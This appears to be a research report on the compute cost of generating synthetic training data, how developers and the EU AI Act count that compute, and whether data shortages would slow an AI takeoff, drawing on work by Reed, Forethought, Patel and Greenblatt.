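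Keeping older synthetic data also helps. When Yu and Xiong kept only the latest round's rewrites, their gain fell from 5.2 times to 2.8 times. Their method rewrites the original human documents in every round, so one round's mistakes don't become the next round's source, as they do in the chain that Shumailov and colleagues studied. In a sample of 500 documents, 99.2% of the rewrites stayed in the same topic cluster as their originals, compared with 42.2% before the generator's reinforcement learning. The rewrites were still somewhat more predictable than human text.

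The stock of human text available to a frontier developer barely grows, but under the square-root rule, each tenfold increase in compute needs 3.2 times as much data. If the first run uses all the human text once, and each later run uses ten times the compute of the last and fills the gap with generated text, human text makes up about 32% of the second run's data, 10% of the third's and 3% of the fourth's. Rewriting the human documents for each run would keep the generated text tied to them, but each document would need more rewrites every time, and the returns to extra rewrites fall quickly.

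The other remedy is to check the generated data. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model got worse at programming when it trained on its own unfiltered solutions, and better when it trained only on solutions that passed its own checks. The paper also reports gains of 10.0 and 6.7 points on two mathematics competition tests, using eight candidate answers per question and the strictest checking. The method used no stronger model, but a model may overlook its own mistakes.

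### Repeating the step over several generations

Epoch AI's estimate of the generation overhead covers a single step from generator to student, but a takeoff forecast depends on that step working many times. The overhead stays the same only if each new model gains as much from longer reasoning as the previous model did, even though the new model has already learned what the previous model's reasoning produced.

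*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which repeats generation, checking and training over several rounds, argues that a better model could generate better data for its successor because it writes better problems, gives more accurate training targets and makes fewer mistakes as a checker. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest precedent, because its search kept finding better moves than the network alone without needing more simulations per move.

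Experiments with language models have been less encouraging. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) chose a task with an exact checker that uses almost no compute. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters saw two examples of a text transformation, such as a change in the format of a name, and had to write a program that performed it. In each round the model attempted new tasks, and the next version trained on the programs that the checker had confirmed, without help from a stronger model. Strozzi ran the process four times and measured the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts. This share rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second on easier tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on harder ones.

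With 64 attempts, the original model did better than the trained one in all four runs. In the run Strozzi describes in most detail, the original solved 68.0% of the easier tasks and the twice-trained model solved 61.5%. As with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, training made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. But it also narrowed the range of solutions the model would try, which makes it a worse generator for a developer with a good filter. Strozzi notes that the exact checker could be part of the cause, since it only confirms programs the model already finds. Strozzi also notes that other researchers have reported new abilities from much longer reinforcement learning.

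In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) ran three rounds of data generation and training with a similar model. The model wrote short Lua programs and predicted four times what each would print. If any prediction was wrong, Schröder added the program to the training set with the correct output from the Lua interpreter. Each round trained a fresh copy of the original model on all the data collected so far.

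| Round | New programs | Accuracy on a fresh exam | Points gained per 100 new programs | Share of its own programs the model got wrong at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 8.3% | – | – |
| 1 | 300 | 8.7% | 0.1 | 84–93% |
| 2 | 600 | 13.8% | 0.8 | 61–71% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 16.7% | 0.2 | 47–54% |

Accuracy doubled with a small amount of training data, and there was no sign of collapse. But the third round improved accuracy less than the second, even though it used twice as many new programs. Each kept program also took more compute, because the model made fewer mistakes on its own programs and had to write nearly twice as many to get one it could learn from.

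As a control, Schröder trained the model once on 2,100 programs that the original model had proposed, the same number as in the three rounds combined. It scored 14.6%. The model trained over three rounds scored 2.1 points higher, but the difference was too small to be conclusive, so most of the improvement came from having more checked data and little, if any, from having a better model to propose it. The same loop produced no gain on tasks in software repositories or with a 27-billion-parameter model.

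Strozzi's results also suggest that extra inference helps a model less after training. Going from 8 attempts to 64 raised the solve rate on easier tasks by 22 points for the original model but only 8.5 for the twice-trained one. If reasoning for longer behaves the same way, the inference multiplier would have to rise with each generation. As an illustration, if the multiplier in Epoch's case doubled each generation, the overhead would rise from 1.05 to 8.4 by the fourth. The multiplier would rise from 10 to 80, close to the range where gains from inference usually level off. These experiments fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models for two or three rounds, and a frontier developer with better checkers and a much wider range of tasks might see the gains shrink more slowly.

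## How much compute developers spend on data, and how it is counted

Most measurements of how much training data a given amount of compute produces come from small models and academic budgets. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars a year on compute and publish little about how much of it goes to data. The public figures are an upper limit, a guess and one writer's recommendation. How this compute is counted also matters, because a developer that leaves data generation out of its training total will appear to have better algorithms than it does.

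### Final runs take a minority of research compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs, the ones that produced the models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applies the same analysis to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

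| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The total comes from company documents, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released about a quarter later, estimated the FLOP behind each model, and converted FLOP to dollars:

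cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu varied the utilisation and the price 50,000 times to get a range. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose compute is very uncertain. Without them the share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%). This is a lower bound because the total still includes the R&D spending on Hailuo.

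The OpenAI total is uncertain. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion. Three years would put it at $3 billion and lower the final-run share to about 8%. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million spent on final runs. Epoch estimated that its run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the geometric midpoints of those ranges give about $390 million.

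These figures don't separate out the cost of data. The other 77% to 90% of R&D spending covers experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and models the companies never released. It also leaves out some of the generation, because Denain and Wu include reinforcement learning in the final run, and most of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. The remainder is therefore only an upper limit on spending for data made before the final run. At OpenAI in 2024 that limit was about nine dollars for every dollar of final training, and the real figure must be well below it.

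The shares also measure spending, and Denain and Wu warn that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. A dollar spent on research therefore buys fewer operations, and final runs would have a larger share if it were measured in FLOP.

OpenAI's figure is two years old and mostly predates large-scale reinforcement learning. Spending has grown a great deal since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the compute used to serve customers (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic has also begun to disclose how it divides its research compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work took 6% of that compute and AI-driven research took 12%, but neither category is data generation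 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

### The guess of 20%

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article in Transformer, puts data generation at "around 20% of compute" and attributes the figure to "some guesses". It gives no name, method or company, so the figure can't be traced to a source. It is also unclear whether the 20% is a share of research compute or of all compute, including what developers use to serve customers.

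The guess is possible. If OpenAI had spent 20% of its 2024 R&D compute on generating data, that would be $1 billion, or two dollars for each dollar of final training. This overhead of 2 is within the range of the earlier estimates, but so are the overheads of 1 and 5 that shares of 10% and 50% would imply. The estimates can't distinguish the guess from a figure half or double its size, so it is little use in a forecast.

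Open projects have published firmer numbers. The company behind Trinity Large reported using more than a million GPU-hours to generate its synthetic tokens, on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100 chips for about a month. That is at least four times the GPU-hours implied by FinePhrase's generation speed, perhaps because the company used larger generators or wrote harder material.

### The argument for 80%

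*Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl's position paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues for a much larger share. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, gives the full reasoning. People sometimes attribute this argument to Hugging Face, but it is Idahl's own, and it concerns open projects with a fixed budget.

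"Data compute" here covers three activities: selecting good documents, rewriting documents, and generating new ones. Suppose that better data lets a developer reach the same capability with one sixth of the training compute. The developer could then spend the other five sixths on the data and be no worse off. In general:

break-even share for data = 1 − 1 ÷ multiplier

A multiplier of 2 gives 50%, 6 gives 83% and 9 gives 89%. The article collects multipliers from published projects and recommends 80% as a cautious figure just below break-even.

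| Project | Main kind of data work | Multiplier | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Filtering | 7.9 | 87% |
| BeyondWeb | Rewriting | 7.7 | 87% |
| OLMo 3 | Curation, with some rewritten mathematics | 6 | 83% |
| FineWeb2-HQ | Filtering | 6 | 83% |
| SYNTH | Generation from seed articles | 10–50 | 90–98% |

The formula is correct, but it gives the most a developer could spend on data and still break even. With a multiplier of 6 and 80% of the budget spent on data, the remaining 20% is equivalent to 120% of the original budget, a gain of a fifth. If the same multiplier took only 2% of the budget, the rest would be equivalent to nearly six times the original budget.

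The article's own example is close to the second case. Scoring and filtering the 15 trillion tokens behind FineWeb-Edu took about 6,000 H100 hours. The whole project took about 80,000, which is 1.6% of a representative run of 5 million hours. The article treats this as a sign that developers underinvest in data. That may be right, but only if spending more would raise the multiplier much further. An 80% share also depends on this, and the table doesn't test it.

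If the multiplier grows as data compute to the power b, the best share of a fixed compute budget to spend on data is b ÷ (1 + b). If doubling data compute doubles the multiplier, b is 1 and the best share is half. For 80% to be best, b has to be 4, so each doubling of data compute must raise the multiplier sixteenfold. In the megadocs experiments, going from 2 rewrites per document to 32 raised data efficiency from 1.29 to 1.64, which corresponds to a b of about 0.09 and a best share of about 8%. The 8% is only an illustration, because data efficiency and the multiplier are different measures, but diminishing returns of any kind put the best share below half.

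The multipliers have problems too. Most compare careful data with raw or lightly filtered web text, and a developer that already filters well can't get the same gain again. Compared with a strong rival synthetic dataset, BeyondWeb made training 2.7 times faster instead of 7.7, which lowers its break-even share to 63%. The OLMo 3 figure compares one developer's entire recipe with another's, so some of the gain may not come from data. Two of the five projects only filtered, which shrinks the supply of text. FineWeb-Edu, for example, kept 553 billion of 15 trillion tokens. The article proposes filtering first, then rewriting to restore the volume. It also notes that multipliers from different studies may not be comparable.

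The case for spending a large share of compute on data is stronger when training is limited by the supply of text. If repeating the text has stopped helping, extra training compute barely improves the model, so developers lose little by using it to generate data instead. Even in this setting, though, SynPro's generator needed only about a quarter of the run's compute.

The other half of the argument is that datasets outlast models. If a dataset trains three generations of models, only a third of the compute used to make it counts towards each, whereas a frontier model is out of date within a year or so. FineWeb has trained several families of models, but it is filtered human text. Generated data may go out of date sooner, since SynPro's best rewrites were tuned to what one student model still had to learn. The article also classes reinforcement learning as "data compute in disguise". That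 may be a fair description, but each new model needs its own attempts, so the durability argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the fastest-growing part of data compute at the frontier.

### How bought data turns into algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. The result depends on what they count as training compute.

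Suppose a developer trains a model on human text with 100 units of compute. A year later, it matches that model by using 40 units to generate better data and 25 units for the training run. Counting only the training runs would suggest that algorithms improved fourfold. With data generation included, total compute fell from 100 units to 65, a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the apparent gain came from the compute used to generate data.

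The size of the error follows from the generation overhead:

apparent gain = full gain × (1 + new overhead) ÷ (1 + old overhead)

In the example, the overhead rose from 0 to 1.6, so the apparent gain is 2.6 times too large. If the overhead stays the same from one model to the next, the error cancels, however high the overhead is, so the trend is distorted only while the overhead is rising. Suppose algorithms seem to improve threefold a year for three years while the overhead climbs from 0 to 2. The total apparent gain is 27-fold, but the gain after counting the overhead is 9-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. A forecaster who extrapolates the threefold rate mistakes the developer's growing use of compute for algorithmic progress.

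METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company would also have had reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. In both cases, an improvement that came partly from more chips was credited to something else.

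Herbie Bradley has proposed splitting algorithmic progress into a part from algorithms and a part from data. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tried to measure such a split in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a representative public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. Newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

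These figures come from runs of at most 10^19 FLOP and ten fairly easy benchmarks. Multiplying the two factors gives about 44, but the newest recipe on the newest data was only about 15 times more efficient than the oldest recipe on the oldest data. The split could also look quite different at the frontier. Patel and the co-author suspect that large models gain less from careful filtering, and some algorithms only help at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, where the same technique gives a gain of 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25.

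They tested no synthetic data, so the factor of 12 comes almost entirely from better selection of web pages. Their compute totals count only the training runs, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and leave out the compute used to filter the text. That omission is probably minor for selected data, as the FineWeb-Edu figures show, but a similar omission could be large for generated data.

### What Anthropic's figure includes

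In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the most direct statement from a frontier developer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that algorithmic progress is the dominant source of recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If those training figures leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, the accounting error described above could explain some of the apparent dominance of algorithmic progress.

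*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. It therefore covers the attempts a model generates while it learns. The clarification doesn't cover text that another model wrote beforehand, so it is unclear whether the total includes rewritten web pages and synthetic solutions. A reply to the post points out that a claim about "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more.

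The error can't be very big unless generation takes far more compute than most estimates suggest. An overhead of 2 would raise a total of 10^26 FLOP to 3×10^26. At the usual estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, that increase equals about one year of progress, so it could not by itself explain several years of gains. An overhead of 10 would account for a little over two years. Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" may also include better data, as most measures do, in which case the statement is compatible with Patel's result.

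The same article contains Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which Kaplan published after OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki released a similar one. Measuring loss avoids the problem of deciding which compute to count. But it can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

### How the European Commission counts it

Regulators have had to settle how to count compute spent on data because some legal obligations depend on a model's training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

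Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers have to add up all compute that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation as part of this total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. The total covers more than the final training run but less than all R&D compute, since experiments that only inform decisions don't update the released model's parameters. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the total for a distilled model includes the training compute of the model it was distilled from.

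The rule can change a model's legal status. A training run of 4×10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, but an overhead of 2 brings the total to 1.2×10^25, which is above it. At AlphaGo Zero's overhead of about 380, a run of 2.6×10^22 FLOP would be enough to reach the threshold.

Developers may use any estimation method that is accurate to within 30%, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. The guidelines describe two, one based on chip usage and one based on the model's architecture. Generated data makes both harder to apply. With the chip method, a developer that applied its training utilisation to generation, where utilisation is lower, could overstate the FLOP several times over. With the architecture method, the developer has to decide which tokens to include, and developers seldom use a generated dataset whole. If a tenth of the text passes the filter, counting only the kept tokens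 gives a tenth of the compute used to generate the dataset.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, had recommended the inclusive approach, with specific exclusions where there are clear grounds. They also warned that synthetic data and self-play blur the boundary between training a model and running one, and that any fixed definition gives developers an incentive to find designs that comply on paper. Generated data offers an obvious way to do this, because distillation and ordinary synthetic data both involve a student learning from a generator's output, but the rule for distillation adds all of the teacher's training compute. If a 10^24 FLOP student learns from a 10^26 FLOP teacher, the total is above the threshold if the process is labelled distillation and below it if it is labelled ordinary synthetic data.

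## Data that generation may not supply

Every estimate of the generation overhead assumes that a model can write the missing data given enough compute. Several writers argue that for many skills it can't, because nobody has recorded people doing the work. If they are right, running a generator for longer won't fill these gaps in coverage.

This matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress by improving its own software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In the fastest of these forecasts, AI first takes over AI research and then learns most other work within months, largely inside a data centre.

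### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that an AI good at everything would quickly follow. Reed, a former GovAI researcher, reasons as follows:

1. A model gets good at a task by practising it.
2. For most tasks, AI companies lack data that would let a model practise.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help where there are no examples.
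4. Simulations can't supply the examples either.
5. So the data will arrive only as companies put AI to work across the economy.

Reed supports the first step by pointing out that AI abilities are uneven. Models have beaten Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lost at noughts and crosses. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says that one engineer spends a week building each environment to fix one observed failure. Reed takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning teaches skills piecemeal, but admits that it may generalise better.

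The second step depends on the difference between text about a task and a record of someone doing it. A public code repository contains the work itself, so a model that learns to predict the text also learns much of the job. Most other work leaves only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Claude, for example, can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

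Reed asks how well AI would write code today if the internet had never existed, and guesses that catching up would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Reed believes most other kinds of work are in that position now. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a student who tries the saxophone once and writes notes for another student who has never played, and so on down the line. Patel thinks AI systems that can only pass notes from one session to the next won't do whole jobs as well as people.

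On the third step, Reed points out that even a huge improvement in learning from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. That is true, but it doesn't establish how long the delay would be. An AI that learned as fast as a person would need perhaps months of real work in a new job, so a forecaster has to know how many real examples it needs, which matters more than the fact that it starts with none.

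Reed gives two reasons for the fourth step. An automated researcher must be able to tell whether a new model is better at a task. Without access to real results, it can only use tests that stand in for them, and such tests can mislead even in programming. According to Reed, project maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a software benchmark. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects isolated AI researchers to keep raising test scores without getting much better at the work.

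The other reason is that some information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so even a very intelligent simulator has no data on this to learn from. Reed calls this a "Hayekian" point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Human entrepreneurs lack this information too, and they still start companies. An AI would therefore need real trials, but not necessarily more of them than a person does.

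Reed makes an exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer. That exception covers a good part of AI research, so the argument seems stronger against the claim that AI will quickly learn everything else than against the claim that it will automate research. But Reed applies the argument to research too, telling Transformer in an interview that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion from the start, because models need data to master the research process itself.

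### Why reinforcement learning may need experts

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which a developer uses compute until a checker finds good attempts, and the model then learns from them. This requires the model to already have some chance of finding the right solution, so Patel argues that developers need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories", or step-by-step records of experts doing tasks, in every field.

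Expert examples can save a lot of compute. If they raise a model's chance of success from one in a million to one in a hundred, each success takes 10,000 times fewer attempts. If the chance is zero, no amount of compute produces a success.

Expert data and compute can therefore replace each other over a wide range, but replacing a given amount of expert data takes steadily more compute as the task gets further from what the model knows.

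Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write example solutions and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. People learn from much less data. Patel calculates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this a nearly million-fold difference, but the ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 at 100 trillion.

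A developer might hope to close the gap with a bigger model, since bigger models learn more from the same text. Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind fitted in 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. In a compute-optimal run, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term (0.28 ÷ 0.34). An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. The data needed would then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Either factor is tiny compared with the gap between models and humans. However, the law describes how well a model predicts web text, and it may be a poor guide to how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new job.

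Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the importance of expert data in an August 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Greenblatt thinks training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers learned which ones to build and used AI to build them. He would expect little difference if developers lost the last two doublings of expert-made data.

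Greenblatt also guessed that frontier developers spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that a small share of spending doesn't make an input dispensable. Oil is about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. Patel is right about this, so spending figures can't settle the question.

Greenblatt suggested an experiment that could test how much post-training progress depends on human experts. A strong model would build two pipelines, both with access to internet data. One would use current methods and very few human experts, and the other would use 2024 methods and a great many. Greenblatt expects the first to do quite well. Patel's measurement of pretraining progress can't replace this test, because selecting better web pages takes chips and engineering but hardly any experts.

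Patel moved somewhat closer to Greenblatt's view after the debate, writing that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that several years of AI progress could happen in one.

### Data better than any expert's

Forethought is more optimistic than Reed, but it grants that developers will find data harder to improve once AI is better than the people who now supply that data. It calls the best data that a developer can easily derive from human expertise or from things people have built the "human-quality ceiling". An expert's recorded demonstration of how to design an experiment is roughly at the ceiling, and a skilled undergraduate's is below it.

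Below the ceiling, a developer can extract good data that already exists in some form by filtering out poor text, turning complex software into a training environment or paying people who have the skill. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. Above the ceiling, nobody has the skill, so AI has to construct the data itself.

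One way to generate data better than experts can write is to have a model think about a problem for much longer than usual, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaGo Zero did this for Go, using search. Another way is to set problems that people can check but can't solve. If a model solves one, its solution is better than anything an expert could have written. Forethought points out that human experts build such tasks, so reinforcement learning has already produced data of this kind. Mathematics is a clear example, and Patel cites AI's breakthroughs there as a reason to expect fast progress wherever answers are easy to check.

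Where checks are good, the ceiling increases the compute needed to generate data but doesn't make generation impossible. The amount of compute depends on the inference multiplier, which rises on harder problems, and the acceptance rate, which falls. Forethought suspects the increase is small, because developers in many fields have been close to the ceiling for some time and progress in those fields plausibly hasn't slowed.

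In fields without good ways to check answers, developers have little to rely on except longer thinking, which doesn't help with every kind of task. Forethought's argument that checking is easier than solving is also weaker when the answer is a business strategy that takes ten years to succeed or fail.

### Techniques nobody has written about

Forethought also concedes that a model could match human researchers on the methods it inherited but fall below them on methods that AI invents, a loss it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, because they have read millions of tutorials, forum answers and codebases that use it. They would have learned much less from the original paper alone. A technique that an AI invents would come with perhaps a few write-ups and no tutorials.

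AI could write the missing tutorials, and the writing itself should take little compute. As an illustration, suppose that a new technique needs ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that a generator with 1 trillion active parameters uses ten times the usual inference for each token:

10^10 tokens × 10 × 2 × 10^12 FLOP = 2×10^23 FLOP

That is 0.2% of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so even 50 such techniques would add only 10%.

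Making the documents informative is harder than generating them. People who wrote tutorials on the Transformer had used it, often for years, and had learned where it fails. A generator with only a few write-ups of a new technique to draw on could produce only guesses about its failures. To do better, AI would have to run experiments and write up the results, and the experiments could take far more compute than the writing.

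For AI research, this seems possible. Forethought notes that an AI company has full access to where the work happens, so it can watch a model fail at a research task, write tests for that task and build an environment to practise it. Reed is more doubtful, and told Transformer that an automated researcher will probably be worse at coming up with new paradigms.

The extra cost should disappear once models learn from as few examples as people do, which Forethought expects only late in a software intelligence explosion. By then, AI might have an advantage over people with newly invented methods, because thousands of copies of a model could practise a method in parallel and build up more experience than any person has had time to gain.

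### Whether a learning method transfers

Forethought accepts that data on ordinary jobs is missing but expects AI to need much less of it. It distinguishes a trained model from the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people now use that ability to study string theory.

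AI companies could also search for such an algorithm deliberately, which evolution couldn't do. Forethought suggests developing a method on coding and mathematics, then testing whether it also works for learning World of Warcraft, accounting software or an old government IT system, and repeating until it does. A few real-world tasks would provide a further check. Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric framework and now works at Forethought, made much the same argument to the publication Transformer.

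Reed anticipated this reply. A developer choosing between two learning algorithms has to test them on the kind of problem it cares about, and Reed doubts that isolated researchers would have a wide enough set of real problems. Forethought answers that the range of digital tasks is already vast. But its examples support a narrower claim than it needs. The Transformer needed a large new dataset in each field it moved into, and AlphaZero learned every game from scratch with an exact simulator. Both show that an algorithm can work in a new field when data is plentiful. Only the human example shows that an algorithm can also learn from little data, and developers still have to find such an algorithm.

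Greenblatt described some informal evidence that models are getting faster at learning new settings. Greenblatt roughly estimates that a recent model can learn as much about a large codebase in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks, whereas earlier models learned about a day's worth. Recent models still fall well short of someone who has worked on the codebase for two years. Greenblatt thinks training on many environments where an AI must adapt as it goes would extend this skill to places like the chip manufacturer TSMC, without any TSMC data in training. But a codebase is text, which is the most favourable case according to Reed.

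Self-driving cars are a less favourable case. Waymo needed orders of magnitude more data than the roughly 20 hours of practice a teenager needs to learn to drive. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning.

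### Recording people at work

If AI still needs real examples, someone has to collect them. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience per job.

Recording this data would take four months, or about 700 hours of full-time work per person, so 1,000 people would record 700,000 hours. At the $150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid the bankers, this would cost about $100 million per job, or $100 billion for a thousand jobs. The cost could be much lower, since most of these people would be doing their normal work anyway.

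*A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, makes a similar forecast by a different route. It estimates current spending on outside data at roughly $7 billion a year and expects more than $100 billion a year by 2030. In its account, developers can buy missing data, but only from the people and organisations that have it. Better algorithms can't replace knowledge that exists only in people's heads, and the essay concludes that the speed of data collection will directly limit the speed of automation.

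Reed told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained the job aloud, developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first round would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. Reed expects such delays to stretch takeoff by several years. Transformer adds that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured to use directly with current methods. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for frontier developers, says a shortage of human expertise already limits that work. McIntyre gives the example of training models to resist attacks, where there is a limited number of top specialists to hire.

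Companies may also refuse to share what they know, since a competitor could end up using it. Forethought expects AI companies to pay well for the data, or to train a private version of a model for each firm, but it describes a case where a sale could fall through. Three companies supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, and an equal split gives each $3. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company is the scarce supplier and takes $4 of it. Each company would therefore do better by holding out while the other two sell, even though all three would gain if they sold together. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would still learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

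Greenblatt raises the possibility that a takeoff wouldn't need most of this data. AI that excelled at designing chips and robots and running factories could transform the world even if it couldn't negotiate a trade deal. But chip manufacturing is Reed's example of work that would be slow to learn from recordings, so the data problem may be harder to avoid than this suggests.

### Price or possibility

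Some of these disagreements are about how much compute it takes to generate data, and others are about whether compute can produce it at all.

| Missing data | What people disagree about | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions better than any expert's, where answers are checkable | The price | Compute per kept example, measured as models pass the best people in a field |
| Material on newly invented techniques | Mostly the price | Training a model on generated text about a technique too recent for its human data, with several amounts of text |
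| Expert demonstrations | The price, unless the model has no chance of success alone | Greenblatt's comparison of two post-training pipelines |
| Results in fields where a test can't stand in for reality | Whether generation is possible | Whether gains in simulation also appear in real results, such as sales |
| Unrecorded know-how | How few real examples AI will need | Real experience needed per new job, as compute for simulated practice grows |

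The measurement in the last row would best distinguish Reed's view from Forethought's. A developer could set aside some real jobs, develop a learning method entirely on digital tasks, and then freeze the method. The developer would count the hours of real work the AI needed in those jobs to match an experienced employee. Customers or employers would judge the results, because Reed distrusts tests that developers write. The developer would then repeat the experiment with ten times as much compute for the digital stage.

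Suppose the AI needs 1,000 hours of real data per job the first time. If it needs 100 the second time, compute is replacing real data, and Forethought's view looks right. If it still needs about 1,000, extra simulated practice isn't helping, and Reed's view looks right for those jobs. A result in between, such as 700 hours, would give forecasters a rate at which generation compute reduces the need for real data.

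## Putting generation cost into a takeoff model

Davidson's framework multiplies the physical compute in a training run by the quality of the software. The small model in this section, which is this report's own, adds a term for generated data:

effective compute = A × T ÷ (1 + r)

T is all the compute a developer spends on a new model, including generating its data. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and r is the generation overhead. When r is 1, half of T goes to generating data and half to training. When r is 0, the formula is the same as Davidson's.

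A forecast depends less on the size of r than on how r changes as T grows. The overhead could stay constant or rise, or some data could be impossible to generate at any overhead.

### A constant overhead

Suppose T grows fourfold a year and a developer runs out of human text, so that the overhead jumps from 0 to 1. Training compute falls by half. At fourfold growth the developer makes up the loss in half a year, and after that effective compute grows as fast as before. In general:

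delay in years = log(1 + r) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

An overhead of 2 delays the developer by 0.8 years, an overhead of 10 by 1.7 years, and even AlphaGo Zero's overhead of about 380 by only 4.3 years. The delays are shorter if algorithms also improve. If A triples each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and an overhead of 1 delays the developer by a little over three months.

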